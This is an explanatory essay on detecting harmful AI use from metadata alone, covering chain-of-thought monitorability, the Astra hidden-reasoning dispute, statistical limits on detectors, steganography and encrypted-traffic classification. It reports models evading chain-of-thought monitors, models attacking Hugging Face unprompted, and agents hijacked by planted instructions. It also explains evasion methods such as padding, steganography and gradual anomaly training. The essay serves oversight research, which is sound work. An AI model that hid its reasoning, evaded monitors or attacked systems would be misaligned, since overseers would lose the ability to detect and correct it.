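# Judging AI model behavior from metadata when the output cannot be read

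## What an overseer can still observe when the text cannot be read

People who oversee an AI language model, inside or outside the company that runs it, mostly do so by reading. They read what users send, what the model answers and the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before an answer, or they have another AI system read it all for them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that watching the chain of thought for misbehavior can work far better than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

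*Content* is the text that a user sends or a model produces. *Metadata* is what someone can record about an exchange without reading it, such as its length, its timing and the account behind it. A detector that uses only metadata is *content-blind*. How well such detectors can identify harmful activity depends a good deal on why the text is unreadable and where the overseer observes the exchange from.

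### Three causes of unreadable text

Someone who wants forbidden help may teach a model a cipher, for instance one that swaps each letter for another, so that the request and the answer look like gibberish to anyone without the key. An overseer who has all the text still cannot read it, but can detect a simple cipher by its high *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Ordinary prose has low perplexity. Steganography, which hides a message inside innocent-looking text, would avoid this sign. OpenAI wrote in its safety report for GPT-6 Astra that it had seen no evidence of the model concealing its reasoning this way.

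Reasoning can also be illegible or absent even when no one has encoded it. Some models write chains of thought that drift into fragments no reader can follow. Others write less of their reasoning down and do more of it in *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text.

Lastly, the text may be legible but inaccessible to the overseer. Encryption hides it from anyone on the network between the user and the provider. Some providers promise *zero data retention*, which means they store no prompts or responses after processing a request, and some run models on protected hardware that hides the text even from their own staff.

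What an overseer can infer from unreadability itself differs among these causes. A customer who writes in cipher is trying not to be understood, which is only a weak reason for suspicion because people also use codes for fun. Illegible reasoning comes from how a developer built and trained the model, so innocent users get it as much as guilty ones. Encryption and retention rules cover hospitals, law firms and everyone else who wants privacy, so their use is almost no evidence of harm.

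### Recurrent depth and the dispute over Astra

Hidden reasoning became a public controversy in September 2026, and following it takes some background on how models compute. A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, produces text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token, it passes numbers once through a fixed stack of layers. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that researchers call the amount of thinking that fits into one such step the model's depth, and that even the best models cannot solve a complex problem in a single step. Instead, they write down an intermediate result and read it back as input. In a standard transformer, a late layer's result can return to an early layer only in this way. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to pass through text, where an overseer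 can read it.

*Recurrent depth*, also known as a looped transformer, loosens that constraint. The model runs some of its layers several times before it produces the next token. If a model has *L* layers and runs a block of *k* of them *r* times, each token gets *L* + (*r* − 1)*k* layers of sequential computation instead of *L*. For example, a hypothetical 40-layer model that runs 20 of its layers four times gets 100 layers per token. Without loops, the same model gets up to 40,000 layers from a 1,000-token chain of thought. Looping this much therefore adds little to what written reasoning offers, but a developer can raise *r*, and none of the extra passes appears as text.

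On September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used such a technique in the model and that it would therefore reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

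Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, quotes another critic, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank. Wildeford pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports that Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but thought that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively.

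According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers answered that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) adds that OpenAI disputed the report and denied that Astra's thinking happens in a hidden layer. The company did say that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was unintentional. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, objected to the report, arguing that reusing layers does not by itself suppress visible reasoning, because it only adds computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do. A model with more passes may need fewer written steps, but so may a bigger model.

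The critics and the company agree that Astra writes down less of its reasoning, which is the point that matters most to an overseer. They disagree about the cause and about what comes next. Raschka's objection seems right within its scope, but it isn't reassuring, because it implies that written reasoning would shrink even if every developer gave up looping.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said much the same within the week. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing" and gave three reasons:

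- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages in training, which blurs the line around the reasoning that OpenAI tries to leave unsupervised so that models have no incentive to disguise it.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

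OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on November 10, gives evidence for the last two. It tracks two proxies: *no-CoT capability*, or how well a model solves problems without a written chain of thought, and *CoT controllability*, or how far a model can reshape its written reasoning. Lower perplexity in the base model (the model as it is after pretraining) and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase controllability, as can training on text generated by other models. From both proxies together, OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as developers scale them up.

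OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect. They measure roughly how much a model could do without leaving a readable trace, but a model that can work silently or disguise its reasoning does not necessarily do so. Lowering perplexity is close to the purpose of pretraining, so ordinary progress puts pressure on the first proxy. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence of that link and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures.

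OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, largely in tests that instructed them to try, and that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely in tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. Reports over the year still point to models becoming harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By December 2, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its tests.

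Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that readable reasoning might be fragile, and urged developers to consider this in their design decisions. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the paper. Constantin adds that it asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the EU's code of practice for AI models turns this request into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

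The trend also weakens content-blind detection, because reasoning that a model never writes down adds nothing to its token count. An overseer who cannot read the chain of thought therefore learns less from its length.

### Where the overseer stands

What remains visible depends on the overseer's position. The table lists four vantage points, from the most distant to the closest.

| Vantage point | Who might occupy it | Signals | Relation to content |
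| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network between user and provider | An internet provider, an employer, a state agency | Packet sizes, directions and timing | Metadata |
| The provider's logs | Safety and security staff at the AI company | Token counts, duration of requests, account activity | Metadata |
| The inference engine, the software that runs the model | Whoever operates the model | The probability that the model gave to each token | Averages such as perplexity say little about the subject; a full record gives away much of the text |
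| The model's internals | Whoever can run code alongside the model | Activations | Content in another form |

All four sets of signals remain available when the text is in a cipher. When network traffic is encrypted, an outside observer can see only the signals in the first row, while the provider still has access to the rest. Under zero data retention, the provider can still compute token counts or probabilities while handling a request, but it cannot go back to the text later to check a suspicion.

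When the model is an agent, meaning one that carries out tasks with software tools, an overseer may also be able to observe its actions. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 experts, concluded that monitoring actions alone gives a baseline of oversight where harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but is not sufficient. Information about actions can include both content, such as the command an agent sends to another computer, and metadata, such as the fact that it contacted that computer 400 times in an hour.

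Activations are not strictly metadata. The model computes them from the text and uses them to compute its next words, so they carry the meaning of the exchange. A detector that reads them is therefore using content, even if no person reads the text. It may be able to tell a harmful request from a harmless one of the same length and timing, which is impossible from packet sizes. Good results from *activation probes*, small classifiers that developers train on activations, are therefore not evidence that monitoring metadata works.

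A provider that promises not to look at its customers' text but runs a probe on every request is still analyzing that text. Keeping only the probe's score is much less intrusive than keeping the conversation, but a score for "asks about explosives" is still information about what somebody wrote. Developers nevertheless have reason to want to monitor a network's internals directly. Pachocki sees great value in combining this with chain-of-thought monitoring. Taylor and colleagues are more cautious. They report that companies are starting to use simple probes in some products, but judge such methods as a whole too immature to make up for what oversight is losing elsewhere.

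### How to count a detector's errors

Whatever its signals, a detector makes two kinds of mistake: it misses harmful cases and it flags harmless ones. Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, with these invented results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

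The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful (here 100 of 1,000, or 10%). *Recall*, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags (90 of 900, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (80 of 170, or about 47%).

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. In this example, the detector wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in ten, yet more than half of its flags are wrong. Precision is the share of flagged cases that a reviewer would find were flagged correctly, while the false-positive rate is an innocent user's chance of being flagged.

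Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold flags more harmful cases and more harmless ones. Precision also depends on the base rate, so a figure from a test set where 10% of cases are harmful does not apply to a service where harm is much rarer.

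## How much any content-blind detector can achieve

### Rare harm and false alarms

On a large AI service, harmful conversations are probably much rarer than the one in ten of the example above. Bayes' formula gives a detector's precision at any base rate. If *π* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are harmful and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all cases that are harmless but flagged.

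Suppose a provider handles one million conversations a day, 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector flags 90 of the 100 harmful conversations. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is about 10,000. Precision is therefore about 0.9%, and a reviewer would have to open about 112 flagged conversations to find a harmful one.

Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would be only 1% even if the detector caught all 100 harmful conversations. For 50% precision at the original recall, the detector could raise no more than 90 false alarms a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

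Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Its example is a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. In the published test results Axelsson reviewed, some detectors that search for known attack patterns came close to that rate, but the anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, mostly missed it by a factor of ten or more.

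Even 50% precision may be too low in practice. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, but studies of people who run power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still had no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark built to study it. They therefore avoid scores that depend on the base rate and report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%. That makes monitors easier to compare, but 10% is about 1,100 times the rate that the provider in the example could tolerate.

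Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested content-blind detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The detectors saw at most the names of the tools the agent used, the number of arguments in each call and the length of what came back. One detector ranked a random hijacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time. At the threshold the researchers had fixed in training, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, and if 0.1% were hijacked, 0.4% would be. With the same error rates and 1 in 10,000 sessions hijacked, about one alert in 2,500 would be correct.

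Monitors that read the content can also have low precision when attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, in which a language model reads the user's request and the agent's actions. On the same data, its precision at a 2% attack rate was 7.3% with one model and 5.4% with another. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested whether language models could detect hidden manipulation in texts, and found that precision fell sharply when only 5% of the texts contained it. Someone who can read the content does, however, have more evidence for checking an alert. Better software can help someone who has only metadata, but only up to a point.

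### The ceiling on any detector

Imagine that a provider records nothing about a conversation except whether it was short, medium or long, with these invented frequencies:

| Length | Harmless conversations | Harmful conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 50% | 20% |
| Medium | 40% | 40% |
| Long | 10% | 40% |

A detector that flags long conversations has 40% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, a difference of 30 percentage points. Flagging medium-length conversations as well raises recall to 80% and the false-positive rate to 50%, so the difference is still 30 points, and no other rule achieves a larger one.

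That maximum is the *total variation distance* between the two columns: the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A detector's flag is such an event, and recall and the false-positive rate are its two probabilities. It follows at once that

recall − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

whatever the detector does with the data. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, state this standard result for monitors of programs written by AI agents. It also has a simple picture, which *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) describes. Plot the best achievable recall against the false-positive rate. A detector that guesses lies on the diagonal, and the total variation distance is the greatest height of the curve above it.

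The provider in the earlier example wanted 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.009%. That requires a total variation distance of almost 90%, so the metadata of harmful and harmless conversations would have to overlap very little.

Even a large distance may not be enough, because the bound is loose at the very low false-positive rates a provider needs. If the provider in the table can tolerate false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless conversations, its best option is to flag a random 1% of long conversations, which catches 0.4% of harmful conversations. The bound would have allowed 30.1%. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) calculated a similar gap for detecting whether a particular record was in a model's training data. With a total variation distance of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the bound allowed about 10% recall,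 while the best possible test reached about 0.2%.

Precision depends more on ratios than on differences. A harmful conversation is four times as likely to be long as a harmless one, so learning that a conversation was long multiplies the odds of harm by four, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,500. To reach even odds from a single metadata pattern, the provider would need one about 10,000 times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. Such patterns may exist, for example when a known criminal group's software always sends requests of one unusual size, but there is no reason to expect them for harm in general.

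Improving the classifier brings a provider closer to the ceiling for the signals it already records, but only recording something new can raise that ceiling. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, the principle that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. If two conversations look identical in the logs, any calculation on the logs gives the same result for both, however large the neural network that performs it. Researchers can estimate the ceiling from labeled examples, as they have for some collections of encrypted traffic.

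Cao and colleagues had AI agents write programs to play games and run services, and checks meant to detect when a program stopped working. For the arcade game Seaquest, they then had the checks also examine statistics picked at random from the program's own records. The checks missed 51% of failures with one extra statistic and under 4% with 32. A separate general-purpose monitor did well on Seaquest but missed 61% of failures in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, because the changes that broke the programs there affected data formats and identities that the monitor did not record.

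People who want to avoid detection can also lower the limit on what a detector can achieve. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text in each attack, the recall of the detector described above fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether the padded attacks would still work on an agent, but padding is easy to add, and attackers choose how long the planted text is.

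### When a hidden message looks like ordinary text

The extreme case is an attacker who removes every difference. Steganographers have studied it for decades through a story about two prisoners who may exchange letters as long as the warden sees no sign of a secret message. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test of whether a letter comes from the distribution of ordinary letters or the distribution of letters with hidden messages.

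Cachin measured the difference between the two distributions by their *relative entropy*, *D*. This is the average, over ordinary letters, of the logarithm of how much more probable each letter is under the first distribution than under the second. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits. If *f* is the warden's false-positive rate and *r* the recall, then every possible test satisfies

*f* log₂(*f*/*r*) + (1 − *f*) log₂((1 − *f*)/(1 − *r*)) ≤ *D*

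The left side grows as the gap between the warden's recall and false-positive rate widens, so a small *D* keeps the two rates close. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least 2^(−*D*) of the hidden messages, which is 93% at *D* = 0.1 bits. If the warden accepts a 1% false-positive rate, recall can rise to about 10%.

When hidden messages match ordinary text exactly, *D* is zero and the inequality implies that recall equals the false-positive rate. Precision then equals the base rate, so a flagged letter is no more likely to contain a hidden message than a random one. This limit applies even to a warden who reads every word, and by the data-processing inequality, a warden who sees only the length of each letter can do no better.

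This protection is incomplete for AI systems. Cachin's bound covers everything the warden observes, but the calculation above assumes the warden sees only the text. A model that hides a message perfectly in its wording might still take longer to write or show unusual activations while writing. If the overseer can record those signals, the comparison should include them, and *D* may no longer be zero.

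Small differences also add up, so only an exact match protects the prisoners indefinitely. For independent letters, relative entropy grows in proportion to their number. At 0.1 bits per letter, 100 letters give the warden 10 bits, and the minimum share of misses falls from 93% for one letter to about 0.1%. Cachin shows that with enough letters a good test can approach this rate of improvement.

A message encrypted with a one-time pad, a cipher that combines the text with an equally long random key, is indistinguishable from random bits. In Cachin's model, the message is perfectly hidden if people normally send random bits, but Cachin adds that no warden would let prisoners send them. A customer who writes to a chatbot in a simple cipher is just as conspicuous.

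Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that the classical approach fails for a model's reasoning because nobody knows what the ordinary distribution looks like. Collecting samples of innocent reasoning would require already knowing which samples contain nothing hidden, which is what the test was meant to determine. Models also differ a lot in how they normally reason. Strange wording can be a harmless by-product of training, and reasoning with hidden content can look normal.

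Anwar and colleagues propose testing what the text lets its readers do. Suppose a chain of thought secretly contains hints for passing a difficult software test. A model that knows the code will do better on the test after reading it, while an equally capable model that does not know the code will gain less. They call the difference between these gains the *steganographic gap*. In controlled experiments, the gap varied with the strength of the encoding. The method does not need the missing reference distribution, and in principle it could detect even a message that Cachin's warden could not. However, the overseer needs the text, a suitable task and a trusted model of comparable ability, and someone limited to metadata has none of these.

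### Adding up weak signals

One way to address the base-rate problem, suggested by Cachin's 100 letters, is to watch an account over time and act only when the evidence has built up. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies this approach to computer security. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms, on the grounds that acting on every alarm is too costly and ignoring them all makes the system useless.

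Suppose that 1 in 10,000 accounts is harmful, and that a signal flags 60% of a harmful account's conversations and 10% of an innocent one's. The odds that an account is harmful start at 1 to 9,999, and each flag multiplies them by 60/10 = 6. Five flags in a row multiply them by 7,776, which raises the probability that the account is harmful to 44%. A sixth raises the odds to about 4.7 to 1, or 82%.

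These are six flags in six conversations. A conversation without a flag is evidence of innocence and multiplies the odds of harm by 40/90, or about 0.44. Six flags in ten conversations leave only a 15% chance of harm, and an innocent user would collect six flags in sixty conversations on average. Suspending accounts after six flags would therefore mostly affect people who use the service a lot. Only about 5% of harmful accounts would produce six flags in a row, so a provider has to keep a running total of the evidence. On average, a harmful account would need about 12 conversations to reach even odds.

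That is still impressive for such a weak signal, but it depends on the flags being independent. For an innocent account, one false alarm must not make the next more likely. In practice it usually does, because whatever caused the first false alarm is still there the next day. For example, a translator sends long documents every morning, and a company's software sends the same template with every request.

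In the example, the chance of harm after six flags in a row falls from 82% to 1% if 1% of innocent accounts have a habit that triggers the signal 60% of the time, as often as harmful accounts do. The overall false-positive rate stays at 10% if the other innocent accounts trigger the signal a little under 10% of the time. For each harmful account, there are now about 100 innocent ones that trigger the signal just as often. Sixty flags in a row would still mean a 1% chance of harm, because further flags only separate these 101 accounts from the rest.

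Real detectors make errors in clusters. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran detectors of AI-written text on web pages and found that false positives were concentrated on particular websites. The likely cause was the sites' page templates, which appear on every page. Someone who counted flagged pages on such a site would become increasingly confident, wrongly, that its text was AI-written.

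Using several different detectors is not necessarily safer than using one detector several times. Cao and colleagues cite an old software engineering finding that separately written programs do not necessarily fail independently. Similarly, detectors that all rely on length will all make errors on the same long documents. Combining detectors can even produce worse results than using one. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested a combination of detectors for AI-generated images whose false-positive rate was 9.4 times that of a single detector. If 1% of images were AI-generated, the single detector's precision would be 57% and the combination's 13%.

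A provider can check for this problem by measuring how often innocent accounts that were flagged once are flagged again. If that rate is far above the overall false-positive rate, multiplying the odds will exaggerate the danger. But the provider must first know which accounts are innocent, which usually requires someone to read content.

### Why unusual activity may be harmless

The examples so far have assumed that harmful and harmless activity differ at least a little in their metadata. Even then, the difference is hard for a provider to use without labeled examples of harm. The provider can learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, as anomaly detectors do, but harmless activity can be unusual too.

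Cao and colleagues measured how often this happens in their setting. They changed the environment in which the AI-written programs ran, sometimes breaking a program and sometimes leaving it working. In three of their five domains, the general-purpose monitor, which had learned the usual ranges of recorded statistics, caught 82% to 100% of the failures but also flagged 52% to 69% of the programs that still worked. A simpler rule, which only checked whether a program's success count had dropped by half, caught over 90% of failures in the same domains and flagged at most 11% of the working programs. This rule directly measured whether programs still succeeded. An overseer who wants to detect harm from metadata rarely has an equivalent measure, because logs don't include a count of harms.

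Abbasi and colleagues found the same confusion in agents. Their detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions meant to be hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many hard negatives the test included. Precision figures for content-blind detectors are therefore hard to interpret unless we know what sort of harmless sessions were in the test.

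Computer security is the clearest case. Companies pay specialists to break into their systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page on its program for customers who do this work, lists penetration testing (a simulated attack) and tests of whether an intruder could evade detection among the activities the program may cover. An authorized test and a real attack can use the same tools in the same order at the same speed, in which case the total variation distance between their traces is zero.

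Even reading the request may not be enough to tell whether it is legitimate. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user might want to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it. The system owner's permission makes the test legitimate, but that permission may not appear in the logs or the request.

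One objection is that a sensible provider would not judge a trace in isolation, because it also knows how old the account is, who pays for it and what the customer has done before. The same trace would be less suspicious from an account that a security firm has held for three years than from one opened yesterday with a prepaid card.

This reply is partly right. Suppose the provider uses account history to find a group in which 1 conversation in 100 is harmful instead of 1 in 10,000. By Bayes' formula, the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which had a precision of 0.9% on everyone, would have a precision of 48% in this group if its error rates stayed the same. But that gain comes from the account history. To find such a group, the provider needs facts about accounts that raise the odds of harm a hundredfold, and it misses any harm outside the group.

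Providers rely on context in this way. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the "trust signals" around them as well as on the model, and describes checking the identity of customers who want fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI also warned that it may limit the use of its more permissive models where it cannot see that use, such as under zero data retention. Identity checks add facts from outside the exchange, which is the only way to improve on the best a detector can achieve when the traces are identical. They also require the provider to know more about its customers, some of whom chose a private service to avoid that.

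Context can also be misleading or missing. Axelsson lists outsiders using stolen accounts and insiders abusing legitimate access among the threats intrusion detection must handle, and both have a good history on record. An attacker can also train an anomaly detector to treat suspicious behavior as normal by introducing it gradually. New customers have no history, and most of them are presumably honest. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its security program, asks for identification and a description of the applicant's professional work, but says these measures are not expected to prevent all misuse.

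I would expect context to be most useful for deciding which alarms to look at first.

A content-blind detector cannot show that any single job is authorized. A verified tester who attacks a system outside the contract leaves the same trace as in authorized work, from the same account and with the same identity check on file. To notice the difference, the provider would have to see the target and ask its owner.

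## Encrypted traffic classifiers and their false positives

Most practical experience with content-blind detection comes from computer networks. Encryption hides what a connection carries, but not the size, direction and timing of its *packets*, the small units in which computers send data. *Encrypted traffic classification* means using these traces to infer which application, site or activity produced the connection. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) write in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* that papers in the field routinely report accuracy of 95% to 99%. They and several other groups have shown that much of this accuracy comes from how researchers build their tests.

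### How a classifier works

The operator of a classifier first records traffic with software that stores each packet's size, its direction and the time since the previous packet. The software then groups the packets into *flows*. A flow is one exchange between two machines, such as a phone and a video server. Opening a web page might produce a flow that begins +500, −1,400, −1,400, −300, +80. The numbers are packet sizes in bytes, positive for packets the user sends and negative for those the user receives.

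The second step turns each flow into *features*, a fixed-length list of numbers. The simplest option is to keep the first 20 sizes with their signs. AppScanner, a method from 2016, computes 18 summary statistics of the packet sizes. Other methods use the duration of the flow or the way its total size grows. Neural networks can take the packet sequence directly and derive their own features.

Next, the operator trains a model on flows with known labels, such as "video call" or "malware". A common choice is a set of decision trees, which sort flows by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the third packet is larger than 1,000 bytes. Training selects the questions that best separate flows with different labels.

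The trained model can then score each new flow against every label, and the operator either accepts the highest-scoring label or flags the flow when its score for some unwanted activity passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues got most of the accuracy of a full flow using only its first 20 packets, though fewer than five were nearly useless. Whisper Leak, an attack that infers the subject of a chatbot conversation, follows the same steps.

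Researchers often compare classifiers by *macro-F1*, on which a perfect classifier scores 1. For each label, F1 combines precision *p* and recall *r* into 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), which is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

### Known sites and the open web

The longest argument about false positives in this field concerns Tor, an anonymity network that passes a user's traffic through three volunteer-run computers called relays. The first relay has the user's IP address and the last has the address of the site, but no relay has both. *Website fingerprinting* is an attempt to identify the site from the traffic between the user and the first relay. Tor sends data in cells of about 512 bytes, so cell size reveals little, but the number, order and timing of the cells differ from page to page.

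In a *closed-world* test, users visit only pages from a fixed list, and the classifier has training examples of every page. By 2014, the best classifiers in these tests identified the right page out of 100 more than 90% of the time. In an *open-world* test, users can also visit other pages, and the classifier has to recognize when a page is not on its list. An overseer looking for harm always faces the open-world problem, because nobody has examples of everything that harmless users do.

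Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, first showed how fragile the closed-world results were. They trained a classifier under one set of conditions and changed a single condition for the test:

| Change between training and test | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second page loads half a second later | 77% | 10% |
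| The user has an older version of the Tor browser | 76% | 16% |
| Training in Leuven, test in New York | 67% | 9% |
| Training in Singapore, test in New York | 76% | 69% |

The last two rows probably differ so much because the machines in Singapore and New York were in data centers of the same company, while the one in Leuven was on a university network. Accuracy also fell below 50% within ten days after training, as pages changed.

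Juarez and colleagues tested a classifier that monitored four popular pages among tens of thousands. It had 80% recall, a false-positive rate of about 2.6% and an accuracy above 90%. If users visited 30,000 pages equally often, however, only 0.4% of the visits it flagged would be to monitored pages. The same Bayes calculation applies to rare harmful conversations. Using the browsing records of a group of real users, for whom the four pages made up 3.5% of visits, the researchers estimated the classifier's precision at 53%. But the four pages were the home pages of Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter, which few eavesdroppers would have reason to monitor. Rejecting low-confidence answers removed over 63% of the false positives, but the researchers still considered the problem unsolved.

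Wang (2018), in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, blamed the design of the attacks, which researchers had built to maximize recall when precision mattered more.

All these studies used traffic that researchers had generated with automated browsers. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) was the first to evaluate an attack on the traffic of real Tor users. It observed traffic at an exit relay, the last of the three relays in a Tor circuit, where the destination is visible but the user's identity is not. The attack was more than 95% accurate when monitoring five popular sites, but accuracy fell below 80% for 25 sites and below 60% for 100.

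On the five sites that were easiest to monitor, a classifier trained on real traffic had an average precision (a summary over all thresholds) of 0.52, while the same method trained on synthetic traffic reached 0.03. Other sets of five sites gave values as low as 0.02 even with real training data, so the choice of sites mattered just as much.

In a test with a broader sample of sites, overall accuracy was around 60%, but for 262 of the 307 sites that appeared, the attack missed more than three quarters of the visits. A few very popular, easily recognized sites pulled the average up. The most frequent of them had over 15,000 visits, and Cherubin and colleagues suspected that it was the Tor browser checking for updates. An overseer could similarly overrate a detector whose average accuracy is high because it is excellent at recognizing one customer's automated job.

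*A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) presents the first dataset of genuine Tor traffic for website fingerprinting research, citing evidence that synthetic data misrepresents the real world.

In *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) make a good case that Cherubin and colleagues weakened the attack by training it at the exit relay. The domain a user visits is visible there but the page is not, so very different pages get the same label. The traffic also looks different there than at the first relay, where a real attack would take place. A real attacker could visit the pages of interest and record their traffic at the first relay. There, the attacker could also separate pages that load at the same time, which removes the problem in the first row of the table.

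Shadbeh and colleagues tried to identify visits to about 100 monitored pages from traffic metadata. They mixed in real traffic from other users, whose destinations they did not know, and trained and tested on different networks. With ten unmonitored visits for every monitored one, a base rate of 9%, the best attack had 95.6% precision and 92.2% recall. This is strong evidence that metadata can identify a known page among real traffic, although the visits to the monitored pages were synthetic.

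A base rate of 9% is nevertheless very high. The two figures imply a false-positive rate of at most about 0.4%. Shadbeh and colleagues chose obscure pages, and they estimate that no more than 1 in 10,000 ordinary visits would go to any of 100 such pages. At that base rate and a 0.4% false-positive rate, precision would be about 2%. A stricter threshold would raise precision but lower recall. The attack is most dangerous to people already under suspicion, because the base rate is higher for them.

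### Test sets that give away the answer

Researchers with a single collection of labeled flows usually assign each flow at random to a training set or a test set. This makes the test unreliable when flows come in groups, because members of the same group end up in both sets and the classifier can succeed by recognizing the group.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much a classifier's score depends on how the data is split between training and testing. Their first dataset, 5G Traffic, has 75 recordings of 15 phone applications, sorted by its creators into six types of service, such as video conferencing and online games. Their neural network reached a macro-F1 of 0.992 with a random split. When they kept all the flows from each recording on the same side of the split, the same network and code scored 0.567. AppScanner's score fell from 0.996 to 0.640.

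Each recording contains a single application on a single device, so anything specific to that recording, such as the state of the network that day, predicts the label.

Sharma and colleagues propose a quick way to find such problems before training a classifier. They train a small decision tree on a single identifying fact that the classifier is not supposed to use, such as the recording number or server address, and measure how well it predicts the labels in the test set. With a random split, the recording number alone scored 0.983 and the server address alone 0.999. Neither contains any information about how an application behaves, so a classifier's score of 0.992 on the same split is no evidence that it can recognize applications. With a split that kept each recording whole, the recording number scored zero, because no recording in the test set had appeared in training.

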